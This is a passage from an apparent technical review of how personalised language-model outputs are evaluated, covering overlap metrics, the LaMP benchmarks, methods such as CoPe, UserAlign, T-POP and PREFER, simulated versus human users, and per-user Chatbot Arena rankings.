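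Ranking accuracy also leaves out the base model. Even with a perfect scorer, Best-of-N helps little if the base model rarely writes what the user likes, which probably happened with humour in the tests of PAD. A related measure, policy accuracy, does include the base model, because it applies the same test to the full score used during guided decoding.

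## Comparing outputs with texts the user wrote

Many people leave a record of their writing, such as headlines, paper titles, tweets and product reviews. Researchers can give a language model the same writing task and measure how closely its output matches the person's own text, called the reference. For a headline, the model receives the article and a few of the journalist's earlier headlines, and the reference is the headline the journalist wrote for that article. Unlike tests on held-out choices, this one covers newly written text, and it costs almost nothing to run. It assumes that people want a model to write what they would have written themselves.

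### ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore

ROUGE-1 counts the words that the output and the reference share. Researchers usually report the version that balances the share of the output found in the reference against the share of the reference found in the output:

ROUGE-1 = 2 × (shared words) / (words in output + words in reference)

ROUGE-L uses the same formula but replaces the number of shared words with the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come in between.

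Suppose the user wrote "City opens new bike lane downtown" and a method writes "New downtown bike lane opens today". Each headline has six words, and they share five, so ROUGE-1 is 10/12, or 0.83. The longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both is "new bike lane", so ROUGE-L is 6/12, or 0.50. The table adds two other possible outputs.

| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
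| New downtown bike lane opens today | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| City closes new bike lane downtown | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Cyclists get their own route through the centre | 0 | 0 |

The false headline gets the best score, and a reasonable paraphrase gets zero.

BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures the share of the output's word runs that also occur in the reference, separately for runs of one, two, three and four words. The score is the fourth root of the product of the four shares, lowered if the output is shorter than the reference. BLEU is therefore stricter about phrasing. The false headline scores 0.54, while the first headline in the table scores zero in the basic version because it shares no three-word run with the reference.

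BERTScore compares texts by meaning. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers that depends on its context, and BERTScore matches each token with the most similar one in the other text, so "cyclists" can partly match "bike". Ma and colleagues prefer word overlap for personalised text, arguing that semantic scores don't capture the small differences in wording that make up a personal style.

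### The LaMP tasks

*LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023) turned several public text collections and one restricted email collection into seven tests of personalisation. Three have a fixed answer: which of two papers an author cited, which of 15 tags a person gave a film, and how many stars a reviewer gave a product. The other four involve writing.

| Task | What the model receives | Reference | Average length |
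|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | Text of a HuffPost article, about 30 words | The published headline | 10 words |
| Scholarly titles | The abstract of a paper | The paper's title | 9 words |
| Email subjects | An email | The sender's subject line | 7 words |
| Tweets | ChatGPT's paraphrase of a tweet | The original tweet | 17 words |

The model can also see some of the user's earlier texts. One version of the benchmark tests the model on users who don't appear in the training data, and the other tests it on later texts by users who do.

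The reference isn't always one person's work. Papers often have several authors, any of whom may have chosen the title, and the benchmark attributes a news article with several authors to the first one named. Most of the texts were also public before developers trained the models, so the training data may include some of the references. Salemi and colleagues included the email task partly for this reason.

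Their results also show that overlap scores can rise without the model learning a person's style. The table gives ROUGE-L for a small fine-tuned model, FlanT5-base, with different examples in its prompt. The last column uses whichever of two search methods worked better for each task.

| Task | No example | A random text by anyone | A random text by the user | The user's most similar text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
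| News headlines | 0.140 | 0.147 | 0.148 | 0.159 |
| Scholarly titles | 0.378 | 0.370 | 0.371 | 0.399 |
| Email subjects | 0.358 | 0.457 | 0.470 | 0.570 |
| Tweets | 0.455 | 0.457 | 0.460 | 0.471 |

A random text by the user was barely more useful than a random text by anyone. If the model were mainly picking up the user's style, any text by that user should have helped. The larger gain came from finding a text on a similar subject. For emails, this may be because messages in the same conversation often share a subject line.

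Overlap also doesn't reliably measure how capable a model is. With the user's texts in the prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 0.133 on headlines for new users, while the older-style FlanT5-XXL scored 0.167. Salemi and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-3.5 is worse, because its results depend heavily on the prompt.

Researchers still use these tests with newer models. *Less Is Personal* (2026) reports ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L on headlines, titles and tweets for Qwen3.5-9B.

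### Questions and recommendations

People who ask a question don't usually write the answer, so personalised answers have to be checked against something else. *LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025) uses posts from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, where each post has a short question and a longer explanation of what the person wants to know. The model being tested is given the short question and the person's earlier posts. A second language model uses the explanation, which the first isn't given, to list the points a good answer should cover. A judge rates the answer from 0 to 2 on each point, and the final score is the average divided by two.

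The benchmark has no reference answers and scores outputs against this personal rubric. *Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization* (2026) scores them in the same way. The rubric comes from the asker's own words, so it is better evidence of what that person wanted than a persona would be. However, it rewards only coverage, so adding material the person didn't ask for doesn't lower an answer's score.

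Salemi and Zamani checked whether the user's history mattered by swapping in a stranger's.

| Model | No history | A stranger's history | The asker's history | The asker's history and a predicted list of points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 0.281 | 0.400 | 0.457 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.416 | 0.347 | 0.428 | 0.453 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.468 | 0.374 | 0.471 | 0.534 |

The largest improvement the paper reports is 62 per cent, for Gemma, relative to using a stranger's history. This figure compares the last column with the second, so it includes the benefit of a trained planner that predicts the points. The asker's history alone improves results by 42 per cent over a stranger's. Much of that gap arises because a stranger's history makes results worse. For GPT-4o-mini, the asker's history was hardly better than no history.

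Rubric scores agreed with human annotators' choice of answer in 73 per cent of cases. The annotators had not asked the questions themselves, but they read the asker's explanation.

*XRec* (2024) tests a model that explains why a recommended product or place would suit a particular user, based on data from Amazon, Yelp and Google. The researchers considered raw reviews too subjective and indirect, so the references are reasons that a language model extracted from each user's review, not the user's own words. They scored outputs with measures of meaning rather than word overlap.

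### CoPe

Bu, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference*, used word overlap to test CoPe, a guided decoding method that imitates one person's writing. Before decoding, they trained a general model for the task on other people's texts, then fine-tuned a small adapter on the user's texts. For each of the user's texts, they also sampled three alternatives from the general model and trained the adapter to favour the user's version over the alternative least typical of the user.

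During writing, CoPe compares the user's model with the general one and picks the token with the highest value of

log p(token | user's model) − α · log p(token | general model)

CoPe considers only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the most probable token under the user's model. Suppose the user's model gives "stunning" a probability of 0.3 and "new" 0.4, while the general model gives them 0.1 and 0.5. With α at 0.3, the setting for short texts, "stunning" scores −0.51 and "new" scores −0.71, so CoPe writes "stunning", the word more typical of this user. With α at 0.1, the setting for long texts, CoPe would write "new".

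The tests covered headlines and titles from LaMP, as well as longer texts (paper abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts) from *LongLaMP* (2024), a later benchmark. The base model was Mistral-7B. The table gives ROUGE-L scores.

| Task | Base model | User's texts in the prompt | General task model | Adapter only | CoPe | CoPe's gain over the general task model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.186 | 0.205 | 0.204 | 0.218 | 0.239 | 17.2% |
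| Reviews | 0.126 | 0.128 | 0.122 | 0.134 | 0.146 | 19.7% |
| Reddit posts | 0.105 | 0.115 | 0.107 | 0.112 | 0.120 | 12.1% |
| Headlines | 0.105 | 0.124 | 0.179 | 0.182 | 0.184 | 2.8% |
| Titles | 0.324 | 0.347 | 0.456 | 0.454 | 0.461 | 1.1% |

Bu and colleagues report the average of the last column, 10.57 per cent, as their main result. Nearly all of this gain comes from the longer texts. The paper gives the gain on the two short tasks as 3.89 per cent, but that is the sum of the two gains, and their average is about 1.9 per cent.

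Only part of CoPe's improvement comes from decoding. Its average gain over the adapter alone is 5.67 per cent, which includes the effect of extra training on alternatives. Bu and colleagues tested the parts separately on abstracts. The adapter alone scored 0.218, rising to 0.232 with the new decoding rule, 0.230 with the extra training, and 0.239 with both. The decoding rule thus added 0.014 without the extra training and 0.009 with it. On headlines it added about 0.002.

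In one published example, the journalist's headline named the photographer Michael H. Rohde and ended with "(PHOTOS)". CoPe's headline did both and scored 0.53 on ROUGE-1, while the adapter's did neither and scored 0.30. The higher score may not reflect the journalist's own style, since the name was in the article and "(PHOTOS)" may have been the website's house style.

For each task, Bu and colleagues tested the 100 users with the longest histories. These users averaged between about 260 and 1,300 earlier texts, depending on the task, so the results don't show how well an adapter would work for someone with ten earlier texts.

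### Picking the best of 64 samples

In a September 2026 study, Ma and colleagues asked whether an ordinary model sometimes already writes what the user would have written. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 64 responses to each prompt, which included the user's profile or a few of their earlier texts. An "oracle" then picked the response with the highest ROUGE-L against the user's own text. No real system could do this, because it would need that text in advance, but the oracle's score is the upper limit for any method of choosing among the samples.

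The study covers nine datasets: three tasks from LaMP, the three subject areas of LaMP-QA and the three sources in XRec. The oracle's score was still rising at 64 samples on all nine. Ma and colleagues conclude that the base model can already produce well-personalised text and that the difficulty is choosing it from among the samples.

They then had four general-purpose reward models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, choose from the same samples. The first column of figures below shows the share of the oracle's gain over a single sample that the best reward model achieved. A negative figure means its choice was worse than a single sample. The next two columns give ROUGE-L for a small ranker that Ma and colleagues trained and for decoding guided by that ranker.

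| Dataset | Share of the oracle's gain, best reward model | Small ranker, best of 64 | Guided decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 4% | 0.159 | 0.136 |
| Scholarly titles | 2% | 0.396 | 0.382 |
| Tweets | 8% | 0.412 | 0.426 |
| Arts questions | −5% | 0.155 | 0.143 |
| Lifestyle questions | −5% | 0.149 | 0.133 |
| Society questions | 0% | 0.150 | 0.140 |
| Amazon | 23% | 0.265 | 0.200 |
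| Yelp | 6% | 0.192 | 0.170 |
| Google | 11% | 0.169 | 0.136 |

The reward models had the user's profile in their input but made little use of it. With one of them, ROUGE-L on titles fell by 0.038 as the number of samples to choose from grew from 1 to 64. This looks like overoptimisation, although the reward models may have scored good titles highly even when they differed from the author's.

### The small ranker

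As the base model processes the prompt, the profile and a response, it summarises each as a list of 3,584 numbers. The ranker, a small neural network with 2.8 million parameters, computes a score from these three lists, so it doesn't have to read the text again. Ma and colleagues trained it to predict how each of 64 responses to a training prompt would rank on ROUGE-L. If a system keeps the lists from generation, the ranker scores 64 candidates in about 0.1 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for a typical large reward model.

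The ranker beat the best general-purpose reward model on every dataset, by 0.010 to 0.048. It had an advantage because it was trained on the measure used to grade it and on the same kind of task, while the reward models had not been trained on the references. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned one of the large reward models on the same kind of labels as the ranker, the fine-tuned model beat a 30-million-parameter version of the ranker on all nine datasets, by 0.004 to 0.026. The small ranker achieved between 12 and 66 per cent of the oracle's gain, and the fine-tuned reward model between 22 and 70 per cent.

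They also used the XRec data to compare the ranker with methods that learn from a user's labelled choices. One of these, GPO, did slightly better than the ranker on all three sources, by about 0.005. A language-model judge with a persona for each user did little better than picking at random.

Some of these differences are too small to trust. The question datasets have only 77, 99 and 108 test prompts, and Ma and colleagues trained each model once, so they could not measure how much results vary between training runs.

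### Steering with the ranker

The ranker can also guide decoding, which avoids generating 64 responses. When the base model is uncertain about the next token, the method calculates which change in the model's internal numbers would most increase the ranker's score, then raises the logits of the tokens that fit that change. When the model is confident, the method keeps the token the model rates most likely.

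On average, one guided response scored about as well as the ranker's choice from two to four samples on the LaMP tasks and on questions, and from only one or two on recommendations. But guided decoding beat the best of 64 samples on tweets and did worse than a single sample on headlines (0.136 against 0.144).

It's doubtful that the steering caused this result. Guided decoding was greedy here, while the 64 samples came from random sampling, which often produces less typical wording. Plain greedy decoding might do just as well on tweets. Ma and colleagues' sensitivity tests give further reason for doubt. When they raised the steering strength from 1 to 10, the score fell on seven of the nine datasets, rose on one and stayed the same on one, and no change exceeded 0.005. A comparison with unsteered greedy decoding would show whether the steering made a difference.

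Length also complicates the comparison. The sensitivity tests limited guided responses to 48 new tokens, about a sentence or two, which is enough for a headline but very short for an answer to a personal question.

### Short texts and long texts

The ranker's gains on short texts level off at around 16 to 32 samples. They mostly keep rising on questions and recommendations, although they also level off on the society questions. Ma and colleagues explain that responses of a few words differ little from each other, while longer ones leave more room for variation. They recommend using few samples for short texts and more for open-ended writing.

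This can't be the whole explanation, because the oracle's score kept rising on short texts as well. Better-matching headlines kept appearing after the ranker had stopped finding them. In short texts, word overlap is very sensitive to single words. One more matching word in a ten-word headline raises ROUGE-1 by 0.1, and the match may depend on whether the journalist wrote "shows" or "reveals", which the prompt may not indicate. In a long answer, a single word hardly matters, and the score depends more on broader features, such as the choice of subjects and overall form, which a ranker can learn to predict.

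CoPe shows a similar difference, with large percentage gains on abstracts and reviews and tiny ones on headlines and titles. Part of the difference comes from the baseline, which was already trained on other people's texts. That training raised ROUGE-L on titles from 0.324 to 0.456 but did almost nothing for reviews and Reddit posts. For short, conventional texts, most of the available improvement seems to come from learning the genre, so knowing about the individual adds little.

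### From overlap to preference

Part of the oracle's gain is luck. Suppose all 64 responses suit the user equally well and their ROUGE-L scores vary only by chance, following a normal distribution with a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest score will then be about 0.27 on average. The oracle's score would be much higher than average even though no response was better than any other. The fine-tuned reward model's results show that some of the gain is predictable, but the rest may be chance overlap that no selector could predict and no user would notice.

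Which response counts as best also depends on the similarity measure. The same response scored highest on both ROUGE-L and BLEU for only 12 to 37 per cent of prompts. Random picks would agree less than 2 per cent of the time, so the two scores are related. But both are standard measures of closeness to the same text, and they usually rank different responses first, so the oracle's choice is not clearly the response closest to the user's writing. Agreement was lowest on the question datasets, at 12 to 18 per cent, although extra samples seemed most useful for longer texts.

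Ma and colleagues reply that the ranker's advantage carries over to BLEU, a measure it never trained on. Its choices had higher BLEU scores than those of all four general-purpose reward models on every dataset, and on recommendations they beat the best of those models by 20 to 64 per cent. This is good evidence that the ranker learned more than a quirk of ROUGE-L. However, BLEU also counts words shared with the same reference, so the result can't show that users would prefer the ranker's choices.

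It also does not show that the ranker learned about individuals. On the XRec data, replacing each user's data with another user's changed ROUGE-L by at most 0.0008, for the ranker and for every other trained method in the comparison. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the base model having already used the profile when it wrote the responses, so the ranker only had to pick the closest one. Another possible explanation is that the ranker learned what reference texts in the dataset usually look like, which would raise the score for every user.

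The target user wrote the references only for the LaMP tasks, although the study states that this is true of all nine datasets. The XRec references are a language model's summaries of reviews, and for LaMP-QA, Ma and colleagues used the generated answers from *Personalized RewardBench*. On six of the nine datasets, high overlap therefore means that the output resembles generated text.

People may disagree with these scores even about which text is closer to the reference. In *ExPerT*, Salemi, Killingback and Zamani (2025) showed annotators two generated abstracts, reviews or Reddit posts and asked which was closer to the user's own text in content and style. Three people judged each of 100 pairs.

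| Measure | Agreement with the majority of annotators |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 47% |
| ROUGE-L | 50% |
| BERTScore | 59% |
| Two existing language-model graders | 69% each |
| ExPerT | 74% |

ExPerT uses a language model to list the points in each text, match them, and check whether the matched passages agree in content and style. The sample included only pairs on which the automatic measures disagreed, so the measures would probably all do better on ordinary pairs. But on these pairs, where the choice of measure mattered, ROUGE-L did no better than chance. ExPerT agreed with the annotators more often when it considered only content (71 per cent) than when it considered only style (62 per cent). Closeness to a reference may therefore depend more on content than on style.

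Su, Liu and colleagues argue more broadly in *CoPA* that tests of personalised answers rely too much on surface similarity, without enough evidence that it reflects what individuals want. For their benchmark, they decide what to measure by looking at cases where one person's choice went against the majority's.

Even a perfect measure of how close an output is to the user's own text would not fully capture what the user prefers. The reference is one text that the user wrote, perhaps in a hurry, and they might have been equally happy with many others. People also ask for help because they want something better than they could write. A researcher who always gives papers dull titles may welcome a livelier one, even though it would get a lower ROUGE score. The assumption that users prefer text close to their own is most reasonable when the output has to pass as the user's writing, as with an email,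 and least reasonable for advice, where people want something they don't already know.

Checking the assumption requires data on people's choices as well as their writing. Pref-LaMP, a benchmark from Rezk and colleagues, combines preference data with texts that users wrote. Ma and colleagues leave a human study to future work.

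## Simulated users, live participants and public votes

Language models that simulate users can cheaply generate any number of reactions to new text. Live participants cost more, and each usually answers only a few questions. Public voting sites collect many choices from real people, but the voters compare whole models, not decoding-time methods.

### How UserAlign chooses its questions

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) tested UserAlign, a form of Best-of-N in which the user replaces the reward model. The base model generates a pool of responses to one request. The user compares them two at a time, and UserAlign then returns the response the user is predicted to like most.

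UserAlign represents each response as a list of numbers and assumes that the user's score for it is a weighted sum of those numbers. It has to work out the user's weights. In the simplest test, two numbers between −1 and 1 describe how spicy and how plant-based a dish is.

Each answer rules out some of the possible weights. Suppose dishes are rated on spice and plants, and the user prefers a curry at (0.6, 0.8) to a roast chicken at (−0.6, −0.7), a difference of (1.2, 1.5). UserAlign discards weights of −1 on spice and 0 on plants, because they would score the curry 1.2 points lower than the chicken, but keeps weights of −0.5 and 1, which would score it 0.9 points higher.

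For the next question, UserAlign shows the user the response that scores highest under its best estimate of the weights, alongside the one that could beat that response by the widest margin under any weights still possible. When this margin falls below a set threshold, UserAlign stops and returns the highest-scoring response, so a lower threshold means more questions.

Discarding weights after a single answer assumes that the user never makes a mistake. Pădurean and colleagues defend this assumption for short sessions on one task, where people usually know what they want. But if 10 per cent of answers were mistaken, only 35 per cent of users would get through ten comparisons without an error. A more cautious version of the method allows for mistakes, and it is the only version that the paper proves finds a nearly optimal response. At most settings, this version had not finished when it reached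 the limit of 199 questions.

### UserAlign's win rate by number of comparisons

The larger tests covered food, travel, questions from an existing dataset (such as describing the main character of *Hamlet*) and images such as concept art for a video game. GPT-4o wrote 20 responses to each text request, and GPT-Image-1 made 40 images for each image request. The models produced half of each set from the request alone and aimed the other half at different interests a user might have. GPT-4o-mini played the user, following a short persona.

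The win rates below are against the same model's response at a temperature of zero. The last column is for a simpler method that learns the weights from 20 randomly chosen pairs.

| Domain | Random pick | UserAlign, 1 comparison | UserAlign, medium threshold | UserAlign, lowest threshold | 20 random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 54% | 75% | 100% after 11 | 99% after 19 | 90% |
| Travel | 59% | 74% | 95% after 12 | 100% after 21 | 85% |
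| Dataset questions | 52% | 65% | 85% after 5 | 96% after 21 | 82% |
| Images | 41% | 58% | 86% after 34 | 95% after 49 | 77% |

UserAlign clearly beats learning from random pairs, but a knockout contest would be a stronger baseline. In a knockout, the user compares two responses, keeps the winner and compares it with the next one in the pool. A consistent user would find the best of 20 responses in 19 comparisons, about as many as UserAlign needed at its lowest threshold.

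A knockout would also do well if stopped early. After t comparisons, the survivor is the best of t + 1 responses. If the zero-temperature response is as good as a typical member of the pool, the N/(N + 1) rule from self-scored Best-of-N applies, with N = t + 1, and the survivor's win rate is 86 per cent after five comparisons, 92 per cent after ten and 95 per cent after twenty. In a test on food with a pool of 1,000 responses, UserAlign's win rates at those points were 87, 91 and 97 per cent, with standard errors of one to three points. The calculation is rough, but the similar rates suggest that UserAlign's careful choice of questions may add little to simply keeping the winner of each comparison.

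### T-POP

*T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses live user feedback to guide decoding. The method generates two responses to each question, token by token. One follows a small reward model's current estimate of what the user likes. The other also favours tokens whose effect on the reward is uncertain, to make the user's choice between the two more informative. The method retrains the reward model after each choice and leaves the base model unchanged.

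GPT-4o simulated the user in the T-POP tests. Its prompt named one of the four attributes from the Amulet tests, such as concision, and GPT-4o chose the response that showed more of it. GPT-4o also used this prompt to judge the responses for the final win rates, while ArmoRM, the reward model used to grade Amulet, scored them separately. T-POP's ArmoRM score averaged 0.52 across three base models, compared with 0.45 for Amulet, though the two were almost equal on Llama-3.1-8B.

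In one experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, the score for concise answers rose from 0.39 without steering to 0.56 after five choices by the simulated user, 0.63 after ten and 0.66 by the end. Amulet scored 0.67 without any choices because it received the preference in words. Learning from choices should be most useful for preferences that people find hard to describe, but these simulated users had preferences that could be stated in one sentence.

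Qu and colleagues also reversed some of GPT-4o's choices at random. T-POP scored 0.649 with 30 per cent of choices reversed, 0.610 with 50 per cent and 0.493 with 90 per cent, and they conclude that it tolerates moderate noise. However, reversing half the choices removes all information about the user's preference, and reversing 90 per cent should train the method to be wordy. Both runs still scored higher than an untrained reward model (0.451), so much of T-POP's gain in this experiment probably came from something other than learning the user's preference.

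Because GPT-4o had a double role in the T-POP tests, two other models also judged the concise answers to check for bias. T-POP's win rate against the unsteered model was 97 per cent with GPT-4o as judge, 98 per cent with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 91 per cent with Qwen3-235B. For answers written with the preference in the prompt, the same judges gave win rates of 97, 73 and 81 per cent. Changing the judge could therefore move a win rate by more than 20 points, even for an attribute as easy to recognise as concision.

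### When the simulated user shares the method's model

In UserAlign's two-number food test, the researchers simulate a user with a formula that scores dishes by the same two numbers UserAlign receives, using randomly drawn weights. This is a reasonable check of the algorithm, because a method that can't learn from such a user is unlikely to learn from anyone else. But the test leaves out most of the ways the method could fail with people.

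A real cook may care about price or preparation time, which the two numbers don't measure. A weighted sum also can't represent some simple tastes. For example, someone may like spicy vegetables and mild meat but dislike mild vegetables and spicy meat. If each dish has a value of 1 or −1 for spiciness and for meat, the scores of the two liked dishes add up to zero, as do those of the two disliked dishes, so no weights can put both liked dishes above both disliked ones.

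The simulated user's mistakes are also independent of one another and most common when two responses are close, as expected. A bored participant might instead start clicking the left-hand response every time. The simulated user's weights never change, either. *Bridging Exploration and Persona* (2026), which describes another method that learns from paired choices, explicitly assumes stable preferences over short interactions.

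In *PREFER*, Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026) compared a simulated user that shared their method's model with more independent ones. PREFER selects sentences from product reviews and has a frozen language model summarise them. It learns how much the user cares about each of ten themes from a score for each summary. With a simulated user built on the same ten themes, the selected sentences had a final usefulness score of 0.40, compared with 0.10 for a version that ignored feedback. Sentences spread evenly over the themes would score zero.

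The gains were much smaller with the other simulated users. The table shows how far learning raised the average feedback, which is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Simulated user | Gain from learning | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same themes, preferences estimated from held-out reviews | 0.0016 | 0.0014 to 0.0017 |
| Themes found separately with another text model | 0.0047 | 0.0037 to 0.0057 |
| GPT-5-mini playing a persona | 0.022 | 0.002 to 0.049 |

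These users turn their opinions into scores in different ways, so the sizes of the gains aren't directly comparable. In the held-out test, PREFER's starting estimate was already very close to the user's preferences, which left little to learn. All the gains are positive, but the last is based on five personas and its interval almost reaches zero. A language model playing a persona at least doesn't share the method's formula, though it has the weaknesses of any language-model judge.

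### People choosing for themselves and for a persona

Pădurean and colleagues also tested UserAlign on 960 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Half role-played a persona, and the rest followed their own preferences. Each person answered 10 comparisons about food or 20 about images, then compared UserAlign's choice with the zero-temperature response without knowing which was which. A session took about seven and a half minutes and paid $1.80.

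| Final choice | Food, persona | Food, own taste | Images, persona | Images, own taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 44% | 44% | 47% | 42% |
| Learned from random pairs | 78% | 77% | 82% | 79% |
| UserAlign | 89% | 86% | 90% | 82% |

Each figure for the two learning methods comes from 120 sessions and has a standard error of about three or four points. Asking people for their preferences clearly helped, including when they judged by their own taste. UserAlign's lead over random pairs is less certain. It was 11 points when people role-played a persona in the food test, but only 3 points, well within sampling error, when people chose images for themselves.

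The response UserAlign returned had often won several of the participant's earlier comparisons. Some participants may have recognised it and picked it again to be consistent, which would raise its win rate. Showing the final pair a day later, or to the same person without the earlier questions, would reduce this effect. Agreement between raters, the usual check on human judgements, is of little use for participants who followed their own taste, because each judged a response chosen for them alone.

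Roy and colleagues ran a smaller human study with 61 volunteers recruited through personal networks. They gave participants viewing scenarios for films and television programmes. For each scenario, participants compared a personalised summary of reviews with a generic one, judging usefulness for the scenario rather than for themselves.

Participants chose the personalised summary in 181 of 259 comparisons, or 69.9 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 62.9 to 76.8 per cent. Roy and colleagues calculated the interval by repeatedly drawing 61 participants at random from the original 61, allowing repeats, and keeping each person's answers together. Treating the 259 answers as independent would have given a narrower interval of about 64 to 75 per cent. Participants rated the personalised summary's relevance at 3.92 out of five on average, against 3.10 for the generic summary.

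The interval covers variation between participants but not between films or scenarios, and Roy and colleagues say that it doesn't extend to new films or scenarios. The study showed that summaries written for a known need are more useful for that need than generic ones, but it didn't test whether PREFER can learn from people's feedback. All the evidence of learning comes from simulated users.

### Rankings from 115 Arena users

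On Chatbot Arena, members of the public ask their own questions, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) studied the 115 users in an Arena dataset who had voted at least 25 times. They ranked 20 models separately for each user, then compared each ranking with the one based on everybody's votes.

They built the rankings in two ways. Under Elo, a system from chess, every model starts with 1,000 points, and the winner of each vote gains

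32 × (1 − 1 / (1 + 10^((loser's rating − winner's rating)/400)))

points from the loser. Between equally rated models, that is 16 points. The Bradley-Terry method instead finds the strengths that best explain all of the user's votes at once.

With Elo, the average rank correlation between a user's ranking and the overall one was 0.43, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. With Bradley-Terry, it was 0.04, with a 95 per cent interval of −0.01 to 0.10. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that overall rankings do not reflect most people's preferences. They suggest that Bradley-Terry is more sensitive to individual taste, while Elo smooths each user's ranking towards the overall one.

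That explanation is doubtful. A user's Elo ratings start out equal and change only with that user's votes, so nothing pulls them towards the overall ranking. Both methods also used the same votes. If people's tastes were unrelated to the majority's, the Elo ratings shouldn't have shown a correlation of 0.43.

The Bradley-Terry figure may instead reflect how hard it is to fit a Bradley-Terry model to so few votes. A model that won all its comparisons has no finite best estimate of strength. If none of a user's votes compare a model in one group with a model in another, the data can't rank one group against the other. In such cases the ranking depends partly on the software's settings.

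### Taste or too few votes

Noise could also explain much of the gap between Elo's 0.43 and perfect agreement. Users asked 59 questions on average, so each of the 20 models appeared in about six of a typical user's comparisons. Six votes between evenly matched models measure a model's strength with a standard error of about 0.8 on the Bradley-Terry scale. Suppose the models' true strengths have a standard deviation of 0.6, which means that a model one standard deviation above average beats an average model 65 per cent of the time. A user who agreed completely with everyone else would still produce a ranking with an expected correlation of only about

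√(0.6² / (0.6² + 0.8²)) = 0.6

For a user with 25 votes, the same calculation gives 0.43. A few very active people raise the average number of votes, so most users probably fall between these two cases. If the assumed spread of strengths is about right, users with identical tastes would have an average correlation of around 0.5, not much higher than the 0.43 observed.

The published interval for Elo, 0.39 to 0.48, shows how precisely the study measured the average correlation over users, not how noisy each user's ranking is, so it doesn't establish whether users' tastes differ. A better check would assign the pooled votes at random to 115 imaginary users, each with as many votes as a real one. These users would have no tastes of their own, so the real users' correlation would be evidence of individual differences only if it were lower than theirs. Even then, some of the difference could come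 from the questions, because a person who mostly asks about programming may favour a different model without having unusual taste.

Gârbacea and colleagues do offer some evidence of real differences. A model given only the topics and writing style of a user's questions predicted that user's Elo ratings with 35 per cent less error than guessing the average, and Bradley-Terry strengths with 12 per cent less. But they measured these errors on only 18 users and chose the model's design by its performance on the same 18, so the true reductions are probably smaller.

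### Estimating tastes from many single votes

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated how widely users' tastes vary. Rather than rank language models for each user, they fitted one statistical model to 115,396 Arena votes from 2024 and 2025, using the accuracy, length, formatting and tone of each response. They estimated that the average user slightly prefers a response with a table, but that 42 per cent of users prefer the same response without one. They also estimated that about 46 per cent dislike emoji and 9 per cent prefer shorter answers.

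This is better evidence that tastes differ, but the estimates treat every vote as if it came from a new person. The same spread would appear if each person wanted a table on some days and not on others. Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these two explanations and recommend following the same users' choices over a longer period.

They also measured how much chance affects each vote. When a language model answered the same prompt several times, the value of its answers to the average user had a standard deviation of 0.56 on the Bradley-Terry scale. The advantage of one model over others on a particular prompt varied by about the same amount, 0.54. A single vote may therefore depend as much on random variation in a model's answers as on which model is answering.

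They used the fitted model to simulate users and estimate how much it helps to know a person's taste. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote ten responses to each prompt, and they compared the chosen one with a single ordinary response. The response chosen for the average user won 56 per cent of the time, and the one chosen for the individual won 61 per cent. Putting up to four of the user's style preferences in the prompt gave a win rate of 68 per cent. Judged by the average user's tastes, those answers won only 49 per cent of the time.

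The researchers collected no new human votes. These win rates therefore have the same weakness as self-scoring, because the preferences that guide each choice come from the same fitted model that scores the result. Links accounted for 42 per cent of the gain from prompting, and the fitted model credits a link whether or not it works. If links had no value, the 68 per cent would fall to 61.

Real systems would also have to learn each user's taste. In another simulation, a system that chose among the responses of ten models learned from 40 of a user's choices. It gained 58 per cent of the extra benefit that knowing the user's taste exactly would have brought, and its win rate against always using Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 53 to 60 per cent. The simulated users' tastes did not change. If real users' tastes shift from one request to the next, 40 past choices would be less useful.

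## Whether the measures agree with one another

A reward model that predicts a user's past choices is only useful if it also leads a language model to write text the user prefers. To check this, researchers score the same methods on two measures and see whether both put the methods in the same order. A common summary is Kendall's tau. For each pair of methods, the two measures either agree or disagree about which is better, and

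τ = (pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / (all pairs)

Five methods make ten pairs. If the measures agree on seven pairs and disagree on three, τ is 0.4. It is 1 when the orders are identical and near 0 when the measures are unrelated.

### Ranking accuracy and policy accuracy

In December 2025, Rezk and colleagues tested whether personalised reward models that rank a user's choices well also guide a language model well. They argue that anyone who proposes such a reward model should show that it improves the language model's writing. Retraining a language model for every user costs too much, so in practice the reward model would have to work through guided decoding.

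The tests used three datasets. Each method learned from one group of people what users have in common, adapted to new users from some of their choices, and was tested on the rest of those choices.

| Dataset | Kind of task | Training users | New users | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR | Summaries of Reddit posts, with simple preferences about style | 10, about 2,100 pairs each | 31, 100 pairs each | SmolLM2, 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters |
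| PRISM | Chat | 1,232, about 22 pairs each | 139, about 15 pairs each | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 7 billion |
| Pref-LaMP | Titles for research papers | 485, about 49 pairs each | 126, about 49 pairs each | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 7 billion |

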